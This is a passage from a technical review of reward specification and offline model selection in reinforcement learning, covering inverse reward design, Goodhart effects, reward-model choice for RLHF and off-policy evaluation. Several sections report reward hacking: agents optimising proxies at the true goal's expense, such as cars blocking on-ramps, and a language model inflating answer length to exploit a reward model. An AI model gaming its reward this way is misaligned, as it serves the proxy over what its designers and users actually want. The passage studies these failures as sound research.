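With ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.01, the agent needs at most 1,571 corrections, even over an endless series of tasks. For the clinic with 72 states, which has 71 unknown rewards, the bound is about 83,000. If the reward is a weighted sum of four features, the bound falls to about 320. A simpler description of the reward therefore reduces the number of corrections needed, just as a coarser state representation reduces the amount of data needed.

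In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with d for any algorithm. The adversary can ask about one state's reward at a time and set R_t so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. Each pass through all the states then produces about d/2 mistakes and only halves the uncertainty. The lower bound therefore grows as d log(1/ε), which for ten rewards and ε = 0.01 is about 33 mistakes, apart from constants. The upper bound grows roughly as d², so the two differ by a factor of about d.

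A bound on the number of mistakes doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the reward. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough to prevent further mistakes, but θ\* remains almost as uncertain as before. The bound also doesn't restrict when mistakes occur, so the agent may perform well for years before an unfamiliar task exposes an error.

People usually demonstrate single courses of action instead of complete policies, so in another version the person watches the agent, stops it when it takes a clearly inferior action and shows what to do from that state on. A demonstration from the start of the task might never reach the state where the agent went wrong. Because chance affects any single demonstration, the agent collects a batch of corrections before each time it rules out candidate rewards. The bound on the number of corrections then grows as d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic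 factors, so making the tolerance ε ten times smaller raises the bound about a hundredfold.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward, test it in a few situations and adjust it until the agent behaves well. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the agent should treat the final reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations. In this setting, the designer is limited and writes an imperfect reward by mistake, whereas in the optimal reward problem the designer deliberately gives the agent a reward other than the objective one because of the agent's limits.

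Their method assumes that a designer is more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w\* be the weights of the intended reward and w̃ the weights of the written one. Then

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp( β × the intended reward earned in training by an agent that uses w̃ ),

where β describes how skilled the designer is. The agent combines this with a prior belief about w\* and uses Bayes' rule to work out which intended rewards are plausible.

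In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass, but forgets that there may be lava. Since there was no lava in training, any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore gives the robot no information about the intended weight on lava, and its belief about that weight remains the prior. Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance that lava is harmless and a 10% chance that crossing it loses 10 points, and a shortcut through lava saves 2 points. The shortcut gains 1 point on average, so a robot that maximizes the average takes it. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward treats the shortcut as a loss of 8 points and goes around the lava.

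Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning on grids where the training map had no lava and 5% of the test map was lava. The worst-case planner entered lava much less often than a robot that optimised the reward exactly as written, even when the planner had no lava detector and had only 50 unlabelled sensor readings. The task was harder when the designer wrote the reward in terms of a classifier's labels, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

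A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable. A clinic that planned this way would never try a new drug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer follow-up questions instead. Their calculations also require solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards, and they assume that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops this assumption but still needs a usable prior over intended rewards.

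### How far a wrong reward can be optimised

A designer who can't find the intended reward may have to use a proxy, a measurable substitute that usually correlates with it. Goodhart's law predicts that a proxy stops being a good measure once it is optimised hard enough. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using small grids, trees and random environments with known true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the proxy was optimised harder. The falls were less severe when the agents were short-sighted, so a short horizon can offer some protection against a wrong reward as well as a wrong model.

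They explain this geometrically, describing each policy by its discounted number of visits to every state-action pair. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward has a direction in which its total increases fastest. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction initially increases both. When the policy reaches a face, it has to change direction and move along that face. The proxy still increases in the new direction, but the true reward may decrease.

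A designer who knows that the angle is at most θ can stop before this happens. The rule is to stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (the steepest possible gain).

For θ = 30°, training stops when progress falls below half the steepest rate, and for θ = 10°, when it falls below 17% of that rate. Training further would decrease at least one reward within the allowed angle. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Without the rule, the true reward fell in only about a fifth of the experiments, so stopping early makes sense mainly when a fall would be very harmful. The rule offers no guarantee if the designer underestimates the angle, and estimating the angle requires some access to the true reward, such as expert judgements.

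Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from behaviour that the designer already considers acceptable, which they call the base policy. They assume a correlation r between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that this policy encounters. If we scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, we can write

proxy = r × true reward + √(1−r²) × noise,

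where the noise is uncorrelated with the true reward. A new policy can seek out situations where the noise is high, but it has to depart from the base policy to do so. The χ² divergence measures this departure and grows quickly when a policy often visits situations that were rare before. The average noise that the new policy collects is at most √χ², so

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in proxy − √((1−r²)χ²) ).

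For example, if r = 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so it no longer guarantees an improvement. One way to use the formula is to subtract a penalty of √((1−r²)χ²) from the proxy during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with a more common one that measures only how much the probabilities of actions change in each state. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changes the action probabilities, but over many steps it can move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward in four of their five environments. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

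| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions only | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same penalty | not tested |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy was always worse than keeping the base policy. In the traffic task, where the proxy was average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. The penalty on states and actions recovered most of the possible gain in the traffic and glucose tasks but little of it in the pandemic task.

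These results are for the penalty strength that earned the most true reward. A designer who did not know the true reward could not have identified that strength. The theory gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires knowing r.

### Choosing a reward model for a language model

Developers of language models face this problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to earn high scores from it. Developers often choose among several reward models by comparing them on benchmarks, which measure how often each model ranks the better answer higher.

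A reward model's benchmark score is a poor guide to the results of training with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on the benchmark is a useful guide for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. For training with algorithms such as PPO, the paper describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, and recommends that developers adapt the recipe behind a top reward model to their own setup instead of using the finished model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared the benchmark ranking of reward models with their ranking by the results of PPO training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.37 for its own benchmark, and 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier ones.

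Benchmark scores are a poor guide for choosing among the best reward models, because these all score highly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that scores on the original RewardBench are typically above 90, where small differences no longer predict how helpful the trained model will be. According to the paper, it matters more how easily a language model can exploit the reward model. In its experiments, a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. On programming tests, the choice of reward model made a difference of less than 1%.

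Errors also differ in how much harm they do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained language models with 13 reward models and found that accuracy measures were better at predicting which reward model would give the best results when they took the harmfulness of errors into account. Another reward model served as the ground truth for judging those results, and a similar pattern appeared when a GPT model judged the answers. Such tests can show which reward model best reproduces the chosen judge's preferences, but not whether those preferences are right.

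### When the expert errs or no reward fits

Demonstrations and corrections are informative only if the designer has a good model of how people make decisions. Skalse and colleagues point out that people are rarely optimal and rarely make mistakes in the way standard models assume. A doctor may prescribe the gentle treatment out of habit or because the pharmacy has run out of the other drug. The method of Amin and colleagues is particularly vulnerable to such mistakes because each correction permanently rules out some rewards. If the clinic's doctor mistakenly insisted on intensive treatment for a group with a recovery chance of 0.1, the agent would conclude that c/b is at most 0.9. This would rule out the true ratio of 1.5, and later corrections would contradict the earlier one.

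A more basic problem is that a suitable reward may not exist. Suppose two drugs, A and B, work equally well, and the clinic accepts either as long as patients stay on the same one whether they are stable or unwell. A reward that expresses this must make "always A" and "always B" both optimal, and switching worse. But if both policies are optimal, both drugs are optimal choices in each state, so switching between them is optimal too. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that there are tasks no reward can express, whether the task is given as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One of their examples is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but must never change it.

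In the drug example, the designer can add the patient's current drug to the state so that the reward can penalize a switch. Which goals a reward can express therefore depends on the state representation, and merging states can rule some out. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise notes that the results of Abel and colleagues apply to rewards defined on the environment's own states. Some goals that balance several objectives or limit risk can also be impossible to express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a reward can express a given ranking of policies.

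For finite environments with known transition probabilities, Abel and colleagues give an efficient test that either finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

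They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning assumes that one reward, θ\*, explains what the person wants in every task. If no such reward exists, the limit on the number of corrections no longer holds, and the person may have to keep correcting the agent indefinitely.

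## Why is held-out data not enough to compare the candidates?

Even if the log contains the objective reward, a designer who has computed policies with several horizons, state representations and internal rewards still has to choose one. This step is easy in supervised learning, where the designer sets aside part of the data before training, measures each candidate's error on it and keeps the best. Suppose the clinic wants a program that predicts whether a patient will be stable next month. With 1,000 held-out patients, by Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate is within 0.043 of the true one with 95% probability. This margin depends only on the number of patients and the range of the error, so it is the same for a rule with two parameters and a neural network with a billion. If the margin has to hold for 125 candidates at once, it grows to 0.065.

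Held-out data works for comparing predictive models because a prediction does not change what happens to the patient. A policy's choices do, so researchers can't score them directly from logged data. They have tried to get around this by reweighting the data, building a model from it, and checking value functions against it.

### Reweighting the log

Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the candidate policy would have been likely to produce. Write π for the candidate and π_D for the behaviour policy. The weight of a trajectory with H visits is

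w = [π(a₀|s₀) / π_D(a₀|s₀)] × … × [π(a_H₋₁|s_H₋₁) / π_D(a_H₋₁|s_H₋₁)],

and the estimated value of π is the average of w times the discounted total reward. If the doctors gave unwell patients the intensive treatment a quarter of the time and the candidate always does, each recorded intensive visit counts four times and each gentle one counts zero. The chances of recovery are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the designer does not need a model of the patients. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over all possible logs, if the doctors sometimes chose every treatment that the candidate would choose and the designer knows how often they did.

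The method is practical for single decisions. Jiang and Xie note that companies use it in contextual bandits and often add a little randomness to their systems' choices so the data will be useful later.

Reweighting recorded trajectories soon becomes unreliable as the number of decisions grows. Suppose the doctors chose between two treatments by tossing a coin at each visit, and the candidate prescribes one treatment in each state. Over 20 visits, a trajectory has a one in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching the candidate throughout. A matching trajectory gets a weight of 1,048,576 and all the others get zero. With 10,000 recorded trajectories, there is a 99% chance that none matches and the estimate is zero. If one does match, the estimate is about 105 times that patient's total reward. The estimate is right on average over many such logs, but the estimate from any single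 log is too inaccurate to use.

If C is the largest ratio π/π_D at any one visit, the error is at most of the order of

V_max √( Cᴴ ln(1/δ) / n ),

where V_max is the largest possible total reward and n the number of trajectories. In the example, C is 2. For a candidate that only raises the chance of intensive treatment from 50% to 52.5%, C is 1.05 and C²⁰ is about 2.7. Importance sampling can therefore evaluate small changes to current practice, but not a policy that departs from it at every visit.

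Jiang and Xie show that importance sampling can fail even when the log has enough data to evaluate a policy. Suppose a problem has one state and two actions, and the log again comes from random choices. A moderate number of records is enough to estimate the average reward of each action, and therefore the value of any policy. Importance sampling still needs exponentially many trajectories, because it treats every sequence of actions as a separate case even though they all pass through the same state.

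The doubly robust estimator reduces the noise by starting from a guess at the candidate's Q-function. For a single visit, the estimate is

V̂(s) + (π(a|s)/π_D(a|s)) × (r − Q̂(s,a)),

where Q̂ is the guess and V̂(s) is its average over the actions that the candidate would take. The data only correct the guess. The result is right on average if either the guess or the assumed behaviour policy is correct, hence the name. For longer sequences, the estimator makes such a correction at every visit, and the weights multiply as before.

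A good guess makes the corrections small. If it cuts them to a tenth of their size, the variance falls by a factor of 100. But with two equally likely treatments, each additional visit can double the variance, so seven more visits can cancel that reduction. Even with a perfect guess, the weights still magnify the randomness in the patients' ratings and recoveries. Jiang and Xie group doubly robust estimation with ordinary importance sampling because the amount of data it needs can also grow exponentially with the horizon.

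### Building a model to test the candidates in

The designer can avoid these weights by estimating a model from the held-out records and computing each candidate's value in it. This relies on different histories leading to the same states. However, the designer must first decide which patients count as being in the same state, and that may be the choice the test was meant to settle.

Suppose half of the clinic's patients have good kidney function and a 0.9 chance of recovery under intensive treatment, while the other half have poor kidney function and a 0.1 chance. Candidate A gives the intensive treatment to everyone who is unwell, and candidate B gives it only to unwell patients with good kidney function. At γ = 0.9, the true average value for unwell patients is 44.1 under A and 47.3 under B. A validation model that merges the two groups has a single recovery chance of 0.5. In this model,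 B looks like a policy that gives the intensive treatment at half of the visits, chosen at random. The estimated values are then 50.9 for A and 49.2 for B, so the designer wrongly picks A, however many records the clinic holds out. A model that separates the groups would rank the candidates correctly with enough data, but it has fewer records for each state.

Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2021) point out in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* that the same difficulty affects policy evaluation in general. The usual evaluation methods have their own settings, including their model class, so a designer who uses these methods to choose among candidates must also choose those settings.

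A validation model can work well when the states are not in question. Jiang and colleagues used one to choose the guidance discount factor, γ, in their random ten-state environments. They randomly divided the recorded transitions into three equal folds. For each fold, they estimated a training model from the other two and used it to compute a policy for each candidate γ. They then estimated a validation model from the remaining fold and calculated each policy's value in it, using the evaluation discount factor of 0.99. They chose the γ with the highest average value over the three folds, and it did nearly as well as the best of three fixed values at every dataset size.

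The success is notable because the validation values are biased. The estimated transition probabilities are right on average, but a policy's value is not a linear function of them. In the original clinic example, the value of intensive treatment for an unwell patient is

V(p) = 60 − 5/(0.1 + 0.9p),

where p is the recovery chance. At the true p = 0.5, this is 50.9. If the validation fold contains only two treated patients, the estimate of p is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The corresponding values are 10, 50.9 and 55, which average only 41.7. With 100 treated patients, the bias is about 0.06 points, while a typical chance error is about 0.7. In general, the bias shrinks faster than the chance error as data accumulate. Jiang and colleagues warn that it can matter in small datasets, where a short-sighted policy may look good because the validation model contains too little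 randomness.

The conditions in these experiments favoured cross-validation. Every candidate and the validation model used the same ten states, and the data came from random actions. The experiments show that held-out data can be enough to choose a horizon, but they do not test a choice between representations or a log in which some treatments are rare.

### Scoring value functions on held-out transitions

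Many algorithms produce a Q-function along with a policy. A designer could compare these functions as in supervised learning, by choosing the one with the smallest average squared error on held-out transitions, but this can select a wrong function over the true one even with unlimited data. The error used here is the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between Q(s,a) and the recorded reward plus γ times the value of the recorded next state. If Q is correct, this difference is zero on average.

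Suppose a starting state gives no reward and leads equally often to a good outcome worth +1 and a bad one worth −1, after which the task ends. Half of the data come from the starting state and half from the two outcomes. With γ = 0.9, the true value of the starting state is 0. At the two outcomes the true value function has no error, but at the starting state it predicts 0 while each recorded target is +0.9 or −0.9. Its score is therefore ½ × 0.81 ≈ 0.41. Now shrink all the values to 55% of the truth. The error at each outcome becomes 0.45, but the targets at the starting state are now only ±0.495. The score is

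½ × 0.495² + ½ × 0.45² ≈ 0.22,

so the wrong function wins.

van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, give the general formula:

average squared temporal-difference error = average squared Bellman residual + average variance of the target.

| Candidate | Squared Bellman residual | Variance of the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
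| True values | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Values at 55% of the truth | 0.101 | 0.123 | 0.224 |

Supervised learning also has a noise term, but it doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same for every candidate. Here the target contains the candidate's own estimate of the next state's value, so the noise is lower for a candidate that predicts about the same value for every outcome. A clinic that selected value functions this way could choose one that gives being stable hardly more value than being unwell, which would leave no reason to use the intensive treatment. In a deterministic environment with deterministic rewards, the variance is zero and the problem disappears.

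With a simulator, the designer can remove the variance by double sampling, which means drawing two independent next states from the same state and action, then multiplying the two temporal-difference errors instead of squaring one. On average, this product equals the squared Bellman residual. In the example, under the true values, the product at the starting state is +0.81 or −0.81 with equal probability, so it averages zero. The designer cannot use double sampling for an individual patient in a log, because each month happens only once. The designer could pair two patients with the same recorded state, but in a large problem few records match exactly, and treating similar patients as identical is itself a state abstraction. ComparePair handles the noise similarly, by averaging the records within each fine state before it measures a change.

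Another remedy is to fit a second function that predicts the average target and use it to remove the variance. Its targets stay fixed while the designer evaluates one candidate, so ordinary held-out data can help tune it. But this remedy requires an extra regression for every candidate, and the result is accurate only if the second function can represent the candidate's Bellman update.

A perfect estimate of the Bellman residual can still lead to the wrong choice. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, describe a function equal to 100 times the true optimal values. Its residual is large, but it ranks the actions correctly, so its policy is optimal. Choosing the candidate with the smallest residual would instead pick the true values plus some random noise, whose policy may be worse. The guarantee Liu and colleagues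 prove therefore requires at least one candidate with a Bellman residual close to zero, and data that cover both the candidate policies and an optimal one.

### Fitted evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the value of a given policy by repeating the Bellman update for that policy and fitting a function to the results each time. It does not multiply weights over whole trajectories. Under Bellman completeness, Jiang and Xie derive an error bound for a closely related method and sketch a similar argument for fitted evaluation. Apart from constants, the bound is

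(V_max / (1−γ)) √( C_π ln(|F|/δ) / n ),

where |F| is the number of functions in the class, n is now the number of transitions, and C_π is the largest ratio between how often the candidate visits a state-action pair and how often the log contains it. In the problem with one state and two actions, C_π is 2 for any horizon, whereas the corresponding factor in importance sampling is 2²⁰ for 20 steps.

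The improvement depends on completeness. Without it, fitted evaluation can diverge, as in the two-state example where the errors grew, and a larger network may make this worse. The designer also has to tune the network, the learning rate and the number of updates, but has no held-out score for doing so. Jiang and Xie stress that even with only two candidate functions, one of them exactly the policy's value function, the standard methods cannot select the right one without a further class of helper functions.

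Liu and colleagues tested fitted evaluation on logged data from two Atari games. They trained 90 policies with Conservative Q-learning, a widely used offline algorithm, varying the number of training steps and the strength of its pessimism. They estimated each policy's value on five datasets. The estimates correlated poorly with the policies' true performance, even though the datasets weren't designed to be difficult. Liu and colleagues also observe that most papers on offline learning avoid the problem by testing different settings in the real environment and reporting the best, which a designer who has only logged data cannot do.

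In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues split a sample of a million transitions from the games Breakout and Seaquest in half, using one half to train the candidates and the other to choose among them. Neither fitted evaluation nor their own method, based on Bellman residuals, consistently did better than picking a policy at random. On Breakout, when all the candidates came from early in training, the residual method tended to pick those with the fewest training steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that none of the candidates' value functions was close to correct and that the least trained ones had small residuals because their values were small. The method did better with candidates from later in training. Fitted evaluation was less sensitive to the list of candidates, but its results varied widely between random seeds.

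Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) reports that many researchers had abandoned Bellman errors as a selection criterion after disappointing results. It introduces a more accurate estimator of the squared residual, which selected policies well on a range of tasks, including Atari games. Liu and colleagues also found that selection by residual worked in simple control problems with good coverage. As data increased, several versions, including one based on the method of Zitovsky and colleagues, converged to the same performance. The two sets of Atari results may differ because of the candidates or the data rather than the estimators. But a designer cannot tell from the log alone whether the list of candidates contains a nearly correct value function.

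### Is choosing easier than evaluating?

Liu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, choosing the better of two policies is not fundamentally easier than evaluating them. Rough value estimates may still be enough when one policy is much better than the other, since the designer only needs to know which is better.

By the union bound, a designer who can evaluate any one candidate needs only slightly more data to evaluate them all and pick the one with the highest estimated value.

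In the other direction, Liu and colleagues show how to turn any selection method into an evaluation method. Suppose we want to know the value of a policy π, which lies somewhere between 0 and 100. We add a new first decision to the problem, where one action ends the task at once with a known reward r and the other starts the original problem. We then use the selection method to choose between a policy that takes r and one that starts the original problem and follows π. We begin with r = 50. If the method chooses the policy that takes r, the value of π is probably below 50, so the next comparison uses r = 25. Otherwise, the next comparison uses r = 75. Seven comparisons narrow the value down to within one point, apart from the selection method's own margin of error. So if selection needed little data in every problem, evaluation would too.

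The known lower bounds for evaluation therefore apply to selection. With A actions and H steps, any method that works in every problem needs at least about

A^(H−1) / ε²

episodes to choose a policy within ε of the best candidate, apart from constants and logarithms. For two actions and 20 steps, the factor A^(H−1) is 524,288. The bound applies even when the states would fit in a small table, because it requires only slightly more than 2H of them. In the earlier example where a single mistake rules out any reward, a log of random choices would reach the reward about once in 524,288 episodes if it took 19 correct choices. Unlike in the problem with one state, the log really does lack the information, and no clever use of it can help.

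The result concerns the hardest problems, and Liu and colleagues note that selection can be easy even when evaluation is hard. For example, if all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right. At the original clinic, patients keep returning to the same few states, so a log would allow accurate evaluation if it included enough uses of both treatments in each state. A designer can avoid the exponential bound only if the environment, the log or the candidates have some favourable property like these.

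### Good coverage and a correct candidate

Held-out data can be insufficient even when its coverage is good and one of the candidates is correct. Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured this in 2019, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They measured coverage by the largest ratio of how often any policy could visit a state-action pair at some step to how often the log contains that pair. In their construction, this ratio is at most 16, there are only two actions and two candidate functions, and every policy's value function is one of those two functions.

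Even so, any algorithm needs on the order of at least S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states. With fewer, it loses a constant fraction of the largest possible value on some problem in the family. A medical record with 100 yes-or-no entries has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the cube root of that is about 10 billion. In supervised learning, the number of examples needed to choose between two functions does not depend on the number of possible inputs.

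The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. The log includes states that no policy can reach in the true environment but that some policy could reach in another environment of the same family. Records from these states create misleading correlations, and when there are very many states, a limited sample is not enough to determine how the reachable ones behave. Data from irrelevant states can therefore do harm, even though the log also covers all the relevant ones.

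A real log comes from policies that people actually followed, so it cannot contain unreachable states. For such logs, Foster and colleagues prove a second bound, proportional to the smallest of three quantities:

S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)),

where C is the limit on the coverage ratio. The second bound is weaker when coverage is good. At C = 64, the smallest value the theorem allows, the middle quantity is only 4, so the bound says almost nothing. At C = 640 it is about a million, and if the number of states and the horizon are also large, the problem is out of reach for an ordinary log.

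These theorems rule out a general method that needs only good coverage and a correct candidate, but not methods with stronger assumptions, including tournaments that compare candidates in pairs. The result also depends on the log being fixed. If the designer could start new trials from the states in the log, known algorithms would succeed, because the class in this construction contains the value function of every policy.

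### Trouble with a single decision

Lee and colleagues removed the horizon from the problem altogether. In their setting, each patient makes one visit, so there are no later states to predict and the recorded reward is the whole outcome. The designer has several linear models of the reward, and model k uses d_k features. For each model, a cautious learner fits the reward, lowers its estimates for poorly covered actions and picks the action with the highest remaining estimate. Compared with any policy π, and apart from constants and logarithms, it loses at most

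ε_k + √(d_k/n) × c_k(π).

Here ε_k is the approximation error and d_k measures the complexity of the model. The last factor, c_k(π), measures coverage and is large if π takes actions whose features are rare in the log. An oracle inequality would guarantee a loss close to the smallest of these bounds. In supervised learning, held-out data can balance approximation error and complexity in this way. Lee and colleagues prove that no method can always balance all three, even when the models are nested, meaning that each model only adds features to the one before. For any factor, however large, there are problems where the loss exceeds the best model's bound by that factor.

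An unbalanced log at the clinic shows how this can happen. Suppose 10,000 patients received the gentle treatment and four received the intensive one. A simple model assumes that the average rating for intensive treatment is always 10% higher than for gentle treatment. A larger model estimates the two averages separately. If the simple model is right, the 10,000 gentle records are enough to show that the intensive treatment is better. If it is wrong and the intensive treatment is slightly worse, the larger model and the same 10,000 records support the gentle treatment. In either case, a designer who knew which model to trust would have a bound on the loss close to zero. But only the four intensive records can distinguish the cases, and if ratings vary much between patients, four are too few. Holding out one or two of them does not help. Whatever rule the designer uses, it risks a much larger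 loss in one of the cases.

Choosing between policies is harder than choosing a method to evaluate a single policy, because the log may cover one policy much better than another. For a single policy, Yi Su and colleagues showed in 2020 that a designer can choose among properly ordered estimators of its value and do nearly as well as with the best of them.

Lee and colleagues also show what is possible if the designer gives up one of the three aims:

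- **If every model is correct**, the designer can compute cautious estimates from all of them and, for each patient, take the action with the highest estimate from any model. This does as well as the best model's bound, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the models are wrong, however, their approximation errors can add up.
- **If the designer accepts a worst-case coverage factor**, two methods can balance approximation error and complexity. The first compares intervals around the estimates of nested models, and its loss is at most 12 times the best model's bound. The second simply picks the model that best predicts held-out rewards. Its guarantee includes a term that shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of held-out records, so halving this term takes 16 times as much data instead of the usual four.
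- **If complexity does not matter**, the designer can use the largest available model.

In simulations, the held-out test performed better than its guarantee suggests. Lee and colleagues compared six nested models that used between 15 and 100 features, of which only the first 30 affected the reward. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for selection. With enough data, both methods came close to the best model, and with less data the held-out test was consistently better than the method based on intervals. Lee and colleagues expect full reinforcement learning to be considerably harder. With a single decision, every model predicts the same recorded rewards, but with a sequence of decisions, the target for each Q-function also includes its own estimate of the next state's value.

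## Which selection methods carry guarantees without new interaction?

A designer who has only logged data can still compare candidate value functions with a guarantee, but must remove the noise that makes the squared temporal-difference error misleading. Every method below does this by averaging over many records, and they differ mainly in which records they average. Unless stated otherwise, the input is a list of Q-functions and a set of transitions that were not used to compute those functions.

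### A second regression for every candidate

In 2011 Farahmand and Szepesvári proposed estimating each candidate's Bellman residual with a separate regression. Zitovsky and colleagues developed a practical version called Supervised Bellman Validation:

1. Randomly assign 80% of the recorded trajectories to a training set and 20% to a validation set.
2. Train the candidate Q-functions on the training set.
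3. For each candidate, train a regression model to predict the recorded reward plus γ times the candidate's highest value at the next state. The prediction estimates the candidate's Bellman update.
4. On the validation set, average the squared difference between the candidate and its estimated update, and choose the candidate with the smallest average.

The designer can tune each regression by held-out error, but the 2011 result also assumes that the regression procedure can approximate the Bellman update, as Xie and Jiang (2020) point out in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*. The coarse model from the ComparePair example values every unwell patient on intensive treatment at 50.9, while the true updates are 54.2 for good kidney function and 47.6 for poor. If the clinic's regression ignored kidney function, it would predict 50.9 for both groups, and the coarse model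 would appear to have no residual.

If the candidates are simulators, the designer doesn't need to design a regression. In their 2025 paper on off-policy evaluation, Liu and colleagues take the value function from one simulator and compute its one-step update in each of the candidates. They keep the update that best predicts the recorded targets. If one of the simulators is correct, the true update is among these, and the error in the estimated policy value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n transitions. With m simulators, the method computes m² updates.

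Comparing simulators by how far their predicted next states are from the recorded ones has the same flaw as the squared temporal-difference error. Suppose a patient's blood pressure goes up or down by one unit with equal probability. A correct simulator draws its own random change, which differs from the recorded one by two units half the time, so its average squared error is 2. A simulator that always predicts no change has an average squared error of 1, so this comparison selects it over the correct one.

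### Choosing among nested classes

A designer may also want to choose the class of functions to search, such as linear functions of 5, 20 or 100 features. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Jonathan Lee and colleagues, studies this choice when the classes are nested and a base algorithm tries to minimize the squared Bellman error within each class. Comparing the estimated Bellman errors of the algorithm's outputs is not enough to choose a class, because estimating those errors requires another function class, whose size must also be chosen.

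Their method instead tests whether a smaller class can represent its own updates. It computes targets from the smaller class's solution and fits both that class and a larger one to them. Both fits use the same targets, so the noise in the targets cancels in the comparison. If the larger class fits clearly better, the method discards the smaller one.

In the earlier two-state example, where repeated fitting made the errors grow, the function with values 1 and 2 updates to 1.8 in both states. The closest function in its class has values 1.08 and 2.16, which are off by 0.72 and 0.36. A class with a separate value for each state fits the update exactly, so the test would reject the smaller class.

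If some class on the list is Bellman complete, the loss depends on the complexity of the smallest such class and shrinks at the best possible rate as data grows, up to logarithmic factors. The method requires the classes to be nested and all candidates to share a discount factor and reward.

### Letting two candidates define the groups

BVFT, short for Batch Value-Function Tournament, is Xie and Jiang's method for choosing among arbitrary Q-functions. It uses the fact that averaging within groups of states is stable, as it is with a state abstraction, but the designer does not have to supply the groups. Jiang and Xie explain in their later review that the values of the two functions under comparison are enough to define them. For candidates f and g, the score of f takes four steps:

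1. Round the values of both functions to a grid.
2. Put two state-action pairs in the same group if f gives them the same rounded value and g does too.
3. In each group, average the recorded reward plus γ times f's highest value at the next state.
4. Take the root mean square of the difference between f and these averages.

BVFT scores each candidate against every candidate on the list, including itself, and selects the one whose worst (highest) score is lowest.

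Suppose a course of treatment has two visits. The first earns no reward and leads equally often to a good outcome worth 2 or a bad one worth 0, which the clinic records at the second visit. The data contain 200 first visits, each followed by a second visit, 100 with each outcome. No two patients have the same medical history, so no state is recorded twice. The average outcome is worth 1, so with γ = 0.9 the true value of a first visit is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The three candidates are the true values, a narrow function that understates the difference between outcomes, and a flat function that gives every patient 0.91.

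| Candidate | First visit | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Squared temporal-difference error | Worst BVFT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Narrow | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Flat | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

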